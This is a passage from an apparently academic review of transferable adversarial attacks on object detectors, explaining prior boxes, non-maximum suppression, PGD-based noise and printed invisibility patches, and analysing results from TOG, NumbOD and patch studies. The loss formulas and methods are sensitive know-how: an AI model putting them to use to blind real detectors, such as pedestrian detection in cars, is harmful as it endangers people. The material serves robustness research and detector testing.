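# Prior boxes, region proposals and attention maps as targets for transferable attacks on object detectors

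## How object detectors produce boxes, and what it means for an attack to transfer

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class label such as "dog" or "bus" and a confidence score. Present-day detectors are neural networks, and like other neural networks they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network's output is wrong. Anyone who has the network's weights can easily compute such an alteration, because the weights determine which small change to each pixel does the most damage. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian from a car's detector usually does not have its weights, so attackers commonly compute the alteration on a freely downloadable detector and hope that it also works on the one they are targeting.

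Attacks often transfer poorly between detectors. Chen, He and colleagues (2020) reported in *Relevance Attack on Detectors* that most earlier imperceptible attacks reduced an unseen detector's accuracy by 5 to 10%. They argued that this was because a detector has many outputs, while a classifier has one, and because detectors differ widely in architecture. Researchers have responded by targeting particular parts of the detector they have access to (its candidate boxes, internal features or attention), on the theory that some parts have more in common with the unseen detector than others.

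### One image through SSD

*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) describes a one-stage detector, in which a single pass through the network produces every box and label. A 300 by 300 pixel image first goes through the backbone, the network that turns pixels into feature maps. A feature map is a grid in which each cell holds several hundred numbers describing the image around that spot. SSD's backbone is VGG16, a network already trained to classify whole images, with its final classifying layers removed. More convolutional layers follow the backbone, and their grids stay the same size or get coarser from one layer to the next. SSD takes its detections from six of the network's feature maps, the finest with 38 by 38 cells and the coarsest with a single cell.

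Every cell carries four or six prior boxes, which are rectangles of fixed place, size and shape. (Liu and colleagues' own term is default boxes.) The full set of six has one box for each of the width-to-height ratios 1, 2, 3, 1/2 and 1/3, plus a second, slightly larger square. On three of the six grids the designers left out the two most elongated shapes, so four remain. The total for a 300-pixel image, a version known as SSD300, is

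$$38^2\cdot 4 + 19^2\cdot 6 + 10^2\cdot 6 + 5^2\cdot 6 + 3^2\cdot 4 + 1^2\cdot 4 = 5776+2166+600+150+36+4 = 8732.$$

Two thirds of the boxes sit on the finest grid, where they serve small objects.

The detection head, a set of small filters that slide over each grid, then gives every prior box a score for each class, including "background", and four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit the object. The shifts are in units of the box's width and height, and the stretches are natural logarithms of the scale factors. A prior box 60 pixels wide with a horizontal shift of 0.1 and a width stretch of 0.2 therefore moves 6 pixels to the right and becomes about 73 pixels wide. On PASCAL VOC, a standard dataset with 20 object classes, the 8,732 prior boxes for one photograph yield 8,732 × 20 = 174,640 object scores.

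On an ordinary photograph nearly all of these are close to zero. But the dog does not raise the score of just one box, and the reason lies in the training. Liu and colleagues treated a prior box as a correct match for a real object whenever the two overlapped by more than 0.5. They chose this rule so that the network could give high scores to several overlapping boxes and would not have to pick out the single best one. Overlap here means intersection over union, or IoU (Liu and colleagues use its other name, Jaccard overlap):

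$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area that } A \text{ and } B \text{ share}}{\text{area that } A \text{ and } B \text{ cover together}}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. A square of 100 by 100 pixels shifted sideways by 20 pixels has an IoU with the original of 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67.

### The same image through Faster R-CNN

A two-stage detector first shortlists regions likely to contain objects, then classifies them. The standard example is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). The image, now larger at about 1,000 by 600 pixels, again goes through a backbone, which in the stronger of the two versions is also VGG-16. A small network, the region proposal network (RPN), then slides over the last feature map. At each position it scores nine prior boxes, here called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. With about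 60 by 40 positions, that makes roughly 20,000 anchors.

For each anchor, the RPN outputs four numbers that adjust the box and an objectness score, which is the confidence that the box holds an object of any class. It does not predict which class. Ren and colleagues removed near-duplicates, which left about 2,000 regions per image, and passed the 300 best to the second stage. These regions are called proposals. The second stage pools the features under each proposal into a block of fixed size, assigns the proposal a class and refines its box again, as summarised in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (Oza, Sindagi and colleagues, 2021).

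Ren and colleagues tested how much the RPN's ranking matters by ignoring the objectness scores and drawing proposals at random. With 100 proposals, accuracy on PASCAL VOC fell from 55.1 to 44.6%; with 1,000, it fell only from 56.3 to 55.8%. Scrambling the ranking therefore does serious damage only when the detector keeps few proposals. An attack on the RPN has to do more than that, for instance by lowering the scores and distorting the boxes at the same time.

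### The same image through DETR

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the detection transformer DETR, which has no prior boxes. Its backbone, a ResNet-50 already trained on image classification, shrinks the image by a factor of 32 in each direction, so an image of 800 by 1,333 pixels becomes a grid of about 25 by 42, or 1,050 positions. The encoder, a stack of six attention layers, updates each position with information from all the others. The decoder then starts from 100 object queries, which are vectors learned in training that stay the same for every image. It updates each query with information from the encoder's output and from the other queries, and a small network at the end turns each query into either one box with a class or the label "no object".

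DETR produces 100 candidate boxes, compared with SSD300's 8,732, and is also trained differently. Carion and colleagues matched each real object to exactly one query, so a second high-scoring box on the same dog counts as a mistake. To check whether the network had learned to avoid duplicates, they ran a duplicate filter on its output. The filter improved results after the first decoder layer but made them slightly worse after the last, where it deleted correct boxes.

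Some later detection transformers depart from this design. *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) covers versions that take their queries from the top-ranked proposals for each image, and it replaces one-to-one matching with a rule based on overlap, much like in older detectors. Some detection transformers therefore have candidate boxes to attack, while others do not. Attackers also do not need prior boxes, because they can compute an attack on an anchor-free detector, which predicts object centres or corners directly.

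All three designs have a backbone, and it is a large part of each. In DETR it holds 23.5 of the 41.3 million parameters, and in SSD it takes about 80% of the computing time. SSD and Faster R-CNN use the same backbone. This makes transfer between detectors hard to interpret. If an attack on the RPN of Faster R-CNN also disables SSD, which has no RPN, it may have worked by damaging the backbone's features, and the choice of target may hardly matter.

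### Why removing the best box is not enough

SSD and Faster R-CNN both use non-maximum suppression (NMS) to reduce a cluster of boxes on one object to a single detection. NMS keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the next highest-scoring box that remains. Liu and colleagues discarded all boxes with scores under 0.01, then ran NMS with an overlap limit of 0.45 and kept at most 200 detections per image.

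Suppose four boxes in the photograph have a high score for "dog", and box A fits the animal exactly. The numbers are invented.

| Box | Left, top, right, bottom | Score | IoU with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 200, 200 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| B | 110, 100, 210, 200 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| C | 120, 100, 220, 200 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| D | 100, 115, 200, 215 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

NMS keeps A and deletes the rest, so the user gets one dog with a score of 0.92. If an attacker lowers A's score to 0.005 and leaves the others alone, A drops out and no longer suppresses the other boxes. NMS then keeps B, which now has the highest score, and deletes C and D. The user still gets one dog, at 0.88 and ten pixels to the right. If the attacker lowers B's score too, C replaces it at 0.81. The dog disappears only once all four scores are low. The final output doesn't show the boxes that NMS deleted, so an attack that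 works from the final output will repeatedly suppress one box only for another to replace it.

University of Maryland's *Invisibility cloak* (2019), a project to print patterns on clothing that hide the wearer from detectors, concludes that an attack has to fool every prior in the image. The four-box example somewhat overstates the difficulty, because neighbouring boxes draw on overlapping patches of the same feature map, so a pixel change that lowers A's score will usually lower B's as well. The attacker still has to include B, C and D in the quantity the attack minimises. DETR has no such set of near-identical boxes, but its queries suppress each other's duplicates through attention, so lowering one query's score could conceivably let another's rise.

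### Measuring the damage

Researchers measure an attack by how far it lowers the detector's mean average precision, or mAP. To compute average precision for one class, they rank all detections of that class across the test images from the highest score to the lowest. A detection is correct if its IoU with a real object reaches a chosen threshold and no higher-ranked detection has already been matched to that object. At each point in the ranking, they plot precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found so far). The area under that curve is the average precision for the class, and the mean over all classes is the mAP. Missed objects, wrong labels and confident boxes around nothing all lower mAP, so a low mAP after an attack does not by itself show which of these errors occurred.

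A detector's score depends heavily on the IoU threshold. PASCAL VOC results traditionally use a threshold of 0.5. COCO, a larger dataset with 80 object classes, averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, which rewards tight boxes. On COCO, SSD300 scored 41.2 at the 0.5 threshold and 23.2 on the averaged measure in 2015; DETR scored 62.4 and 42.0 in 2020. In the dog example, losing A does not lower the score at a threshold of 0.5, because B's overlap of 0.82 still counts as a hit. On the averaged measure, B passes only seven of the ten thresholds. A 20-point drop in one paper is therefore comparable with a 20-point drop in another only if both used the same thresholds, and the detector's score before the attack also matters.

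### Surrogate, target and budget

The attacker computes the attack on the surrogate, a detector whose weights they have (white-box access). The target is the detector they want to fool without seeing its weights (a black box). A "targeted attack" is a separate term for an attack that forces one particular wrong answer. Transfer is the harm that an attack computed on the surrogate does to a different detector.

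The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Chen and colleagues, for example, allow 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel with the value 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. Within such a budget the standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it, in essence, as

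$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the surrogate's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The method keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the same small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that has left the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ back to its edge. With steps of 2 and a budget of 16, a pixel that moves the same way ten times stops at 16 instead of reaching 20.

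Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD on small image classifiers from up to 100,000 random starting points for a single image. The final losses were almost equal, but the perturbations were far apart. An image therefore has many different perturbations that fool the surrogate about equally well, and the attacker cannot tell from the surrogate's loss which of them will fool another model.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that plain iteration fits the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. Their remedy is to let each step remember the earlier ones:

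$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{t+1})$$

$J$ is again the loss, $g_t$ is the running total of past gradients, and $\mu$ is the share of that total carried over to the next step. With $\mu = 0$, the formula reduces to plain iteration. Dong and colleagues tested it in 2017 on image classifiers, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as one of the targets. A single large step fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the target on 28.2%. Plain iteration fooled the surrogate on 100% but the target on only 22.8%. Adding momentum kept the surrogate figure at 100% and raised the target figure to 48.8%. Against classifiers hardened with adversarial examples from several models, the same attack reached 15.2% at best. These networks are old and classification is a simpler task than detection,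 but the central lesson that success on the surrogate is a poor guide to transfer has held up well enough.

Neither formula specifies the loss, and attacks on detectors differ mostly in which loss they use. An output loss uses the network's predicted scores or boxes, for example by summing all objectness scores. A feature loss uses the intermediate feature maps and may push them away from their clean values without regard to any box. *Corrupting Attention* (2026), an attack on detection transformers, runs ordinary PGD on a loss with no detection term.

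A transfer result is more impressive the more the surrogate and target differ. Chen and colleagues' figure of 5 to 10% for earlier attacks applied even to two detectors that differed only in their backbone. Transfer between SSD and Faster R-CNN is a weaker test than it may look when both use VGG16, because the two detectors, though rather different, start from closely related features.

### Faint noise and visible patches

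A perturbation under a budget like Chen and colleagues' may change every pixel, but only slightly. A patch overwrites one small region, can use any colours inside it, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) state in *Give Me Your Attention* that they do not require the patch to be imperceptible, and *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) also describes unrestricted perturbations in specific regions. Some of Lovisotto and colleagues' patches cover 0.5% of the input, which in a 224 by 224 pixel image is a square about 16 pixels wide.

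PGD can also optimise patches, with the full range of pixel values as the budget. Faint noise works only if the attacker can edit the image file or the camera signal, whereas a patch can be printed on paper or cloth. A printed patch has to keep working as the angle and light change, so the Maryland group applied random changes of perspective, brightness and contrast to its pattern during the optimisation. A patch size of 0.5% can't be converted into an equivalent ε, such as 16, so results for the two kinds of attack are little evidence of which is stronger.

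### Four things that go by the name of attention

The word "attention" turns up in the titles and methods of many of these attacks, with at least four meanings.

Ren and colleagues described the RPN as the attention of their detector because it directs the second stage to certain regions. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into a weight for each pixel. The weight is the sum of the scores of all proposals that cover the pixel, divided by the total number of proposals, and calculating it doesn't involve a transformer. For example, if 60 of 300 proposals cover a pixel on a dog, with an average score of 0.9, that pixel gets a weight of 0.18. A pixel of sky covered by three proposals with an average score of 0.1 gets 0.001. The weights concentrate a feature loss on the places where objects are.

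Several methods produce an explanation heat map by tracing a prediction back through the network and estimating how much each pixel contributed to it. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020) calls this map "attention" and reports that the maps look alike across three classifiers with different architectures. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of map for detectors but call it a relevance map, which is less confusing. An explanation method computes the map after the network has made its prediction, so the network does not use the map to reach it.

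*A transformer's attention weights.* These are numbers that the network does use. In each attention layer every position has a query vector, which here means any position's request for information and not only DETR's 100 object queries, and a key vector against which the layer compares the queries. Lovisotto and colleagues give the weights of one attention head as

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

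where $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys after the head's learned projections and $d_k$ is their length. The softmax makes the weights in each row add up to 1, so that one position can gain only at the expense of others. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an attacker lifts the last score from 0 to 5, the weights change to 0.05, 0.02 and 0.94, and the first two positions have all but dropped out of the calculation. An attack can aim at the weights or at the raw scores before the softmax. Lovisotto and colleagues and *Corrupting Attention* both choose the raw scores.

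Attention can also mean a learned mask that belongs to the attack rather than the detector. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) built an attack that learns where in the image a perturbation does the most harm and concentrates it there. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* presents the method as independent of architecture, and it also works on convolutional detectors that have no attention weights to disturb.

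## Lowering the scores of prior boxes: invisibility patches, TOG and NumbOD

The most direct way to make a detector miss an object is to lower the score of every prior box that covers it. The University of Maryland clothing project did this with a patch, and *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) measured how well such patches transfer to other detectors. Two later attacks, TOG and NumbOD, use faint noise instead. All three rely on losses computed from the detector's output. Wu and colleagues' control experiments make it harder to conclude that detectors share a weakness in their boxes, even if these attacks transfer.

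### A loss that counts every box

Because non-maximum suppression replaces any box that drops out with a neighbour, Wu and colleagues minimise a sum over all the boxes:

$$L(P) = \operatorname{mean}_{I,\theta}\Big[\sum_i \big(\max(0,\ 1+s_i)\big)^2\Big]$$

$P$ is the patch and $I$ is a training image. A rendering function pastes a resized copy of the patch on each person in the image, with a random change $\theta$ in lighting and angle. The detector then gives each prior box $i$ in the patched image a raw score $s_i$, which is positive if the box seems to hold a person and negative if it does not. A box with a score above −1 adds $(s_i + 1)^2$, and other boxes add nothing. The mean is over images and random changes.

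Suppose the four dog boxes' confidences of 0.92, 0.88, 0.81 and 0.64 come from the usual logistic function. Their raw scores are then 2.44, 1.99, 1.45 and 0.58, and they add 11.8, 9.0, 6.0 and 2.5 to the loss, for a total of 29.3. Suppressing box A removes only 11.8 of that, so the optimisation still has to lower the other three scores to reduce the rest. Because the loss is squared, it puts the most pressure on the highest-scoring box. The cut-off at −1, a confidence of about 0.27, keeps the patch's limited number of pixels from being used on boxes whose scores are already low enough.

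The score $s_i$ is the RPN's objectness score in Faster R-CNN and the strength of the "person" class in the one-stage YOLO detectors.

The RPN in Faster R-CNN detectors passes on the highest-ranked proposals however low their scores are, and scrambling the ranking does little harm when the detector keeps many proposals. Lowering objectness alone should therefore rarely hide a person, unless the person's boxes fall below a great many background boxes in the ranking. A patch that does hide people from Faster R-CNN has probably also damaged the features that the second stage uses to classify them. Wu and colleagues report only the final accuracy for these detectors, so we can't use their results to separate the two effects.

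### Training on many images and several detectors

Wu and colleagues optimised each patch on 10,000 photographs of people from COCO. At every step, the surrogate detects people in a random batch of photographs, the rendering function covers each person with the patch, and the gradient updates the patch's pixels. Because each batch shows different people, this procedure favours patterns that work across many photographs. A small penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels keeps the patch smooth and made it slightly more effective. On one Faster R-CNN model, average precision (AP) for "person" fell to 24.5 with the penalty and 26.9 without it.

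For an ensemble, the sum runs over several detectors as well as their boxes:

$$L_{\text{ens}}(P) = \operatorname{mean}_{I,\theta}\Big[\sum_j \sum_i \big(\max(0,\ 1+s_{ij})\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of box $i$ in detector $j$. A pattern that works on only one detector leaves the other detectors' terms in the loss high, so training should favour patterns that work on all of them. But the sum is unweighted, so a detector with more boxes or larger raw scores has more influence on the patch.

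### Which patches transferred

The main experiment used two versions each of YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both Faster R-CNN versions have a ResNet-50 backbone, but R50-C4 makes its proposals from a single feature map, while R50-FPN uses a pyramid of maps at several resolutions. The table gives AP for "person", in percent, with the patch added digitally. Bold marks results for a patch tested on its own surrogate.

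| Patch | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| R50-C4 | **24.5** | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| R50-FPN | 20.9 | **23.5** | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | **10.7** | 18.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | **17.8** |
| YOLOv2 + R50-FPN | 20.0 | **23.2** | **17.5** | 39.0 |

Wu and colleagues correctly concluded that YOLO patches transfer well to Faster R-CNN. The YOLOv2 patch did more damage to each Faster R-CNN model than that model's own patch did. Their claim that Faster R-CNN patches do little to YOLO is too broad, because the R50-FPN patch cut YOLOv2 from 63.6 to 22.6, though the R50-C4 patch did fail on YOLOv3.

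Ensemble training gave disappointing results. The patch trained on both YOLOv2 and R50-FPN was slightly less effective against R50-FPN than the patch trained on YOLOv2 alone, and YOLOv3's AP rose from 18.1 to 39.0. With a larger ensemble that included YOLOv3, its AP was still 29.8. The unweighted sum may partly explain these results, or one small patch may not be able to hold a pattern that works against every detector.

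Wu and colleagues also retrained the detectors from scratch, giving targets with the same design but different weights. Most patches still worked, but the YOLOv3 patch was less effective on the retrained YOLOv3, even though the arrangement of boxes was the same. AP was 36.1 on the retrained model, against 17.8 on the original. With a grey patch, the retrained model's AP is 57.5, so the learned pattern removed a further 21 points, compared with 48 on the original.

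*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also reports strong transfer from YOLO detectors to Faster R-CNN and in the other direction, where Wu and colleagues had seen little. Its patches were generally more effective on INRIA, a dataset of pedestrian photographs, than on COCO.

### How much of the damage is covering-up

A patch over someone's torso hides part of their body, whatever is printed on it. The plain grey patch measures the effect of this covering alone. The last column below is the drop in AP with the grey patch divided by the drop with the learned patch.

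| Learned patch | Target | Fall with grey | Fall with learned patch | Grey as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50-C4 | R50-C4 | 32.8 | 54.2 | 61% |
| R50-FPN | R50-C4 | 32.8 | 57.8 | 57% |
| R50-C4 | R50-FPN | 32.2 | 50.8 | 63% |
| R50-FPN | R50-FPN | 32.2 | 58.7 | 55% |
| YOLOv2 | YOLOv2 | 15.6 | 52.9 | 29% |
| YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | 16.0 | 63.5 | 25% |
| R50-C4 | YOLOv3 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 67% |

On the two Faster R-CNN models, more than half of the AP drop from a Faster R-CNN patch comes from simply covering part of the object. Wu and colleagues stress that every learned patch cut every detector's AP by at least 29% of its clean value. In the weakest case, the R50-C4 patch on YOLOv3, a grey rectangle accounts for two thirds of the drop.

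Grey is not a perfectly neutral baseline, since a patch of random noise did less harm, leaving R50-C4 at 53.0. With noise as the baseline, occlusion accounts for 47% of the R50-C4 patch's effect on its own surrogate. In the supplement, Wu and colleagues tried pictures of a cat and a dog and a crop from a painting by Seurat, all of which left the Faster R-CNN models between 48 and 52, close to the result for the grey patch. The learned patches bring the models about 20 to 30 points lower, so their patterns do matter.

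Two patterns that other researchers had optimised to fool image classifiers did less harm than plain grey, leaving R50-C4 at 51.9 and 61.5 and R50-FPN at 54.0 and 61.3. This is evidence against the idea that any pattern that disrupts a classification network will also disrupt a detector built on one, but it is weak because the patterns were optimised on other networks and had not been tuned to work on a person's torso.

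The comparison between the two Faster R-CNN patches is perhaps the most informative. The R50-FPN patch lowered R50-C4's AP to 20.9, while R50-C4's own patch lowered it only to 24.5. If an attack worked by exploiting the exact layout of the surrogate's boxes, R50-C4's own patch should have been more effective. Optimising against a surrogate that detects people at several resolutions may instead lead to a more general pattern. Chance in a single training run could also produce a gap of 3.6 points.

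The patches also cover part of the object, which makes it harder to tell from the results across classes whether they attack objectness in general. On PASCAL VOC, a plain grey patch cut AP for horses from 84.5 to 22.7. The patch made to hide people cut it to 8.3, but the one made to hide horses cut it only to 27.9, a smaller drop than the grey patch caused. The "person" patch is the strongest of the three on most classes. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because people appear alongside almost everything else in the training photographs.

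### From the screen to paper and cloth

Printed patches are less effective than the digital results suggest. In 630 photographs taken at 15 places, posters of the learned patches still beat the control patterns, but R50-FPN lost only a little accuracy, whereas the YOLOv2 patch had cut its accuracy from 82.2 to 21.5 in the digital test. Sweatshirts with YOLOv2 patterns hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time and did not transfer well to other detectors. Wu and colleagues got only slightly better results when they photographed small printed figures under easier conditions, so they attribute most of the loss to the camera's pixelation, compression and automatic processing.

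The YOLOv2 poster performed poorly when held upside down, although it covered the same area with the same colours and textures. This is good evidence that the detectors respond to the specific pattern.

FCOS, an anchor-free detector, was the most vulnerable to the posters, even though no anchor-free detector was used in training. Wu and colleagues thought the posters might be hiding the centre of the body, which FCOS relies on, but control posters that hid the same area did not fool it. FCOS was quite robust to the patterns when they were on clothing.

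### TOG: the training loss turned against the image

*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) attacks the same scores with faint noise optimised separately for each image. Each pixel value can change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Training a detector adjusts its weights to minimise a loss with terms for objectness, box position and class. TOG instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image by projected gradient descent, so that each step brings the detector's output closer to a list of detections that the attacker wants.

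For the vanishing attack the list is empty. The box and class terms count only those prior boxes that are responsible for an object, and an empty list has none, so both terms are zero. What remains, up to a constant factor, is

$$-\sum_i \log(1-\hat{C}_i),$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the objectness of box $i$. Like Wu and colleagues' loss, it sums over every box and pulls hardest on the confident ones. A companion paper, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), accordingly defines vanishing by the objectness term alone and lists the other variants in the same way. The table gives its white-box results on PASCAL VOC, as mAP in percent.

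| Variant | What the gradient does | SSD300 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 76.11 | 67.37 |
| Vanishing | Lowers objectness in all boxes | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| Fabrication | Raises objectness in all boxes | 0.57 | 1.24 |
| Mislabelling, likeliest wrong class | Swaps the labels, keeps the boxes | 2.53 | 2.14 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | Swaps the labels, keeps the boxes | 1.44 | 1.44 |
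| Untargeted | Raises all three terms for the correct answer | 0.86 | 2.64 |

The fabrication attack uses the vanishing attack's objective with the sign reversed. Both bring mAP close to zero, whether the detector misses every object or reports many that aren't there.

Chow and colleagues also trained a single noise pattern to make objects vanish from any image. It was weaker, as expected. In *TOG*, it cut the accuracy of a YOLOv3 model from 83.43 to 14.16, but that of SSD512, a version of SSD for larger images, only from 79.83 to 46.17.

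### Why the effect can change on the way

Chow and colleagues tested how these attacks transfer by computing each variant on SSD300 for a photograph of a person riding a bicycle, then running other detectors on the perturbed images. On SSD512, which shares SSD300's design and backbone, the vanishing attack still removed both objects, and the fabrication attack still produced many false ones, though fewer. The attack that had relabelled both objects as buses on SSD300 made SSD512 report extra objects instead. The attack that had relabelled the person and bicycle as a dog and a horse failed altogether. On a YOLOv3 model with a different backbone, the fabrication attack still worked, while the vanishing attack caused a different kind of error.

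One photograph cannot show how often this happens. Chow and colleagues attribute it to detectors having different weaknesses, which is true but not very specific. The way detectors turn features into boxes suggests more concrete reasons.

SSD has no separate objectness score and treats "background" as one more class, so a vanishing attack on SSD has to raise the background score relative to those of the other classes. YOLOv3 outputs objectness and class probabilities separately. A feature change that makes SSD classify an object as background could leave YOLOv3's objectness above the threshold and alter its class probabilities, in which case YOLOv3 would still detect the object but mislabel it.

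Because non-maximum suppression works class by class, an attack meant to mislabel an object may also fabricate extra ones. On the surrogate, the attack gives all the boxes around the cyclist the same wrong label, and suppression reduces them to one. If the target's boxes are split between "bus", "car" and "person", suppression keeps the highest-scoring box in each class, and the target detector reports three objects instead of one.

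An attacker who needs a pedestrian to disappear therefore can't rely on a transferred vanishing attack, even if the target's mAP drops sharply. The detector may still detect the pedestrian but label it as a dog, in which case the car may still brake.

### NumbOD: model-agnostic, but white-box

In *NumbOD* (2025), Zhou, Li and colleagues object that attacks like TOG depend on particular detector components, and state that TOG cannot attack Sparse R-CNN, which has neither an RPN nor conventional prior boxes. Chow and colleagues, however, had described TOG as independent of any special structure. The basic TOG method needs only a training loss, which Sparse R-CNN also has, so the objection probably applies more to TOG's published variants than to the basic method.

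For each real object, NumbOD selects the $k$ predicted boxes with the highest IoU. It then selects the $k$ boxes with the highest IoU among those with the correct label, which gives up to $2k$ targets per object. The attack moves the corners of these boxes towards the image's top left corner, so that the boxes shrink to nothing. It also lowers the score of the correct class and raises the background score.

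In the dog example with $k = 2$, both selections consist of A and B. They leave out box C, whose score of 0.81 would be enough to keep the dog in the output. This omission seems to matter little on the surrogate. With a budget of 8/255, NumbOD cut Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 50.98 to 0.38, while TOG cut it to 8.90 in the same comparison. All the overlapping boxes have to fail, but the loss evidently does not have to include every box, presumably because neighbouring boxes use much the same features.

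The frequency part uses a wavelet transform, which splits an image into smooth areas and fine detail such as edges and texture. With $\phi$ for the smooth part, $\psi$ for the fine part, $\delta$ for the noise and $J_d$ for a measure of difference, the attack also minimises

$$J_{fa} = J_d\big(\phi(x),\phi(x+\delta)\big) - J_d\big(\psi(x),\psi(x+\delta)\big).$$

This shifts the noise from the smooth areas into the detail, where Zhou and colleagues expect it to do more harm and be harder to see. Their tests give some support to the claim about harm, since removing any one term of the loss reduced the damage to Faster R-CNN. There is less support for the claim about visibility, because the attack scores close to plain PGD, at 0.17 against 0.18 on one measure of image difference.

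The frequency part of NumbOD might make the attack transfer less well, though, because it pushes the noise toward high frequencies. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study of patterned clothing that hides pedestrians from high-mounted cameras, cites earlier work in which smooth, low-frequency perturbations transferred better because they fit the fine details of one model less closely.

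We don't know whether that matters in practice, because Zhou and colleagues report no black-box results. Their attacker has full access to the detector under attack. "Model-agnostic" means that the same method runs on nine detectors, including Deformable DETR, where it cut mAP from 60.79 to 1.69. They computed new noise for each detector using its own weights. The method is useful for people testing their own detectors, but these results are not evidence that noise computed on Faster R-CNN would harm Deformable DETR.

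### Similar boxes, or similar scores?

The patch results show fairly clearly that the surrogate and target do not need similar prior boxes for a patch to transfer. A poster made on YOLOv2 still worked against FCOS, which has no prior boxes. Similar boxes are not enough either. If they were, the YOLOv3 patch would have worked better on the retrained YOLOv3.

A better explanation is that both detectors score objectness, but it also has problems. The YOLOv2 patch lowered a "person" score during training and then worked on Faster R-CNN, whose RPN scores objects of any class, so the two detectors do not necessarily compute the same quantity. And if attacks could transfer between any detectors that somehow separate objects from background, they should transfer to almost every detector. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies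 for Object Detection*, found that modern noise attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors such as DINO, although these also have to decide whether each candidate is an object.

The main alternative explanation for transfer is shared features. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested noise on object detectors and on segmentation models, which outline objects pixel by pixel. The noise transferred between models with similar architectures, even when their tasks differed, and between backbones of the same type but different depth. This suggests that the backbone matters more than the output under attack. However, a shared backbone does not guarantee transfer. In Chow and colleagues' cross-detector tests, TOG noise made on Faster R-CNN barely affected SSD, though both use VGG16. A shared backbone also doesn't explain why a YOLOv2 patch works better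 against R50-FPN than R50-FPN's own patch, since the two detectors have different backbones.

The best-fitting explanation is that detectors with different prior boxes learn partly similar features for telling a person from the background, and that a patch optimised over thousands of photographs exploits some of these shared features. Noise fitted to a single image is less likely to do so. Testing this properly would require keeping one backbone's weights fixed, attaching heads with different prior boxes, and measuring how well the same attack transfers between them.

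## Attacking region proposals: DAG, R-AP and TransRPN

A two-stage detector classifies only the regions that its region proposal network (RPN) proposes. An attacker can therefore try to make the detector mislabel those regions, as DAG did in 2017, or try to stop the RPN from proposing good ones, as R-AP did in 2018. Neither attack transferred well. TransRPN, published in 2021, transferred far better, and its paper attributes this to the RPN, which it calls a "common bottleneck" of object detectors. But TransRPN disturbs feature maps and ignores the RPN's scores and boxes, so shared features may explain its success better than the RPN does.

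### DAG: a wrong label for every proposal

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). For each image, DAG randomly pairs every class with a wrong one, so that "dog" might become "train" throughout. It then minimises

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f_{l_n}(X,t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X,t_n)\big].$$

Here $X$ is the image, $t_n$ is a proposal, $l_n$ is its correct class and $l'_n$ is the wrong class the attacker wants. The function $f_c$ gives the detector's raw score for class $c$. Lowering $L$ means lowering the score for "dog" and raising the score for "train" for every proposal on the dog.

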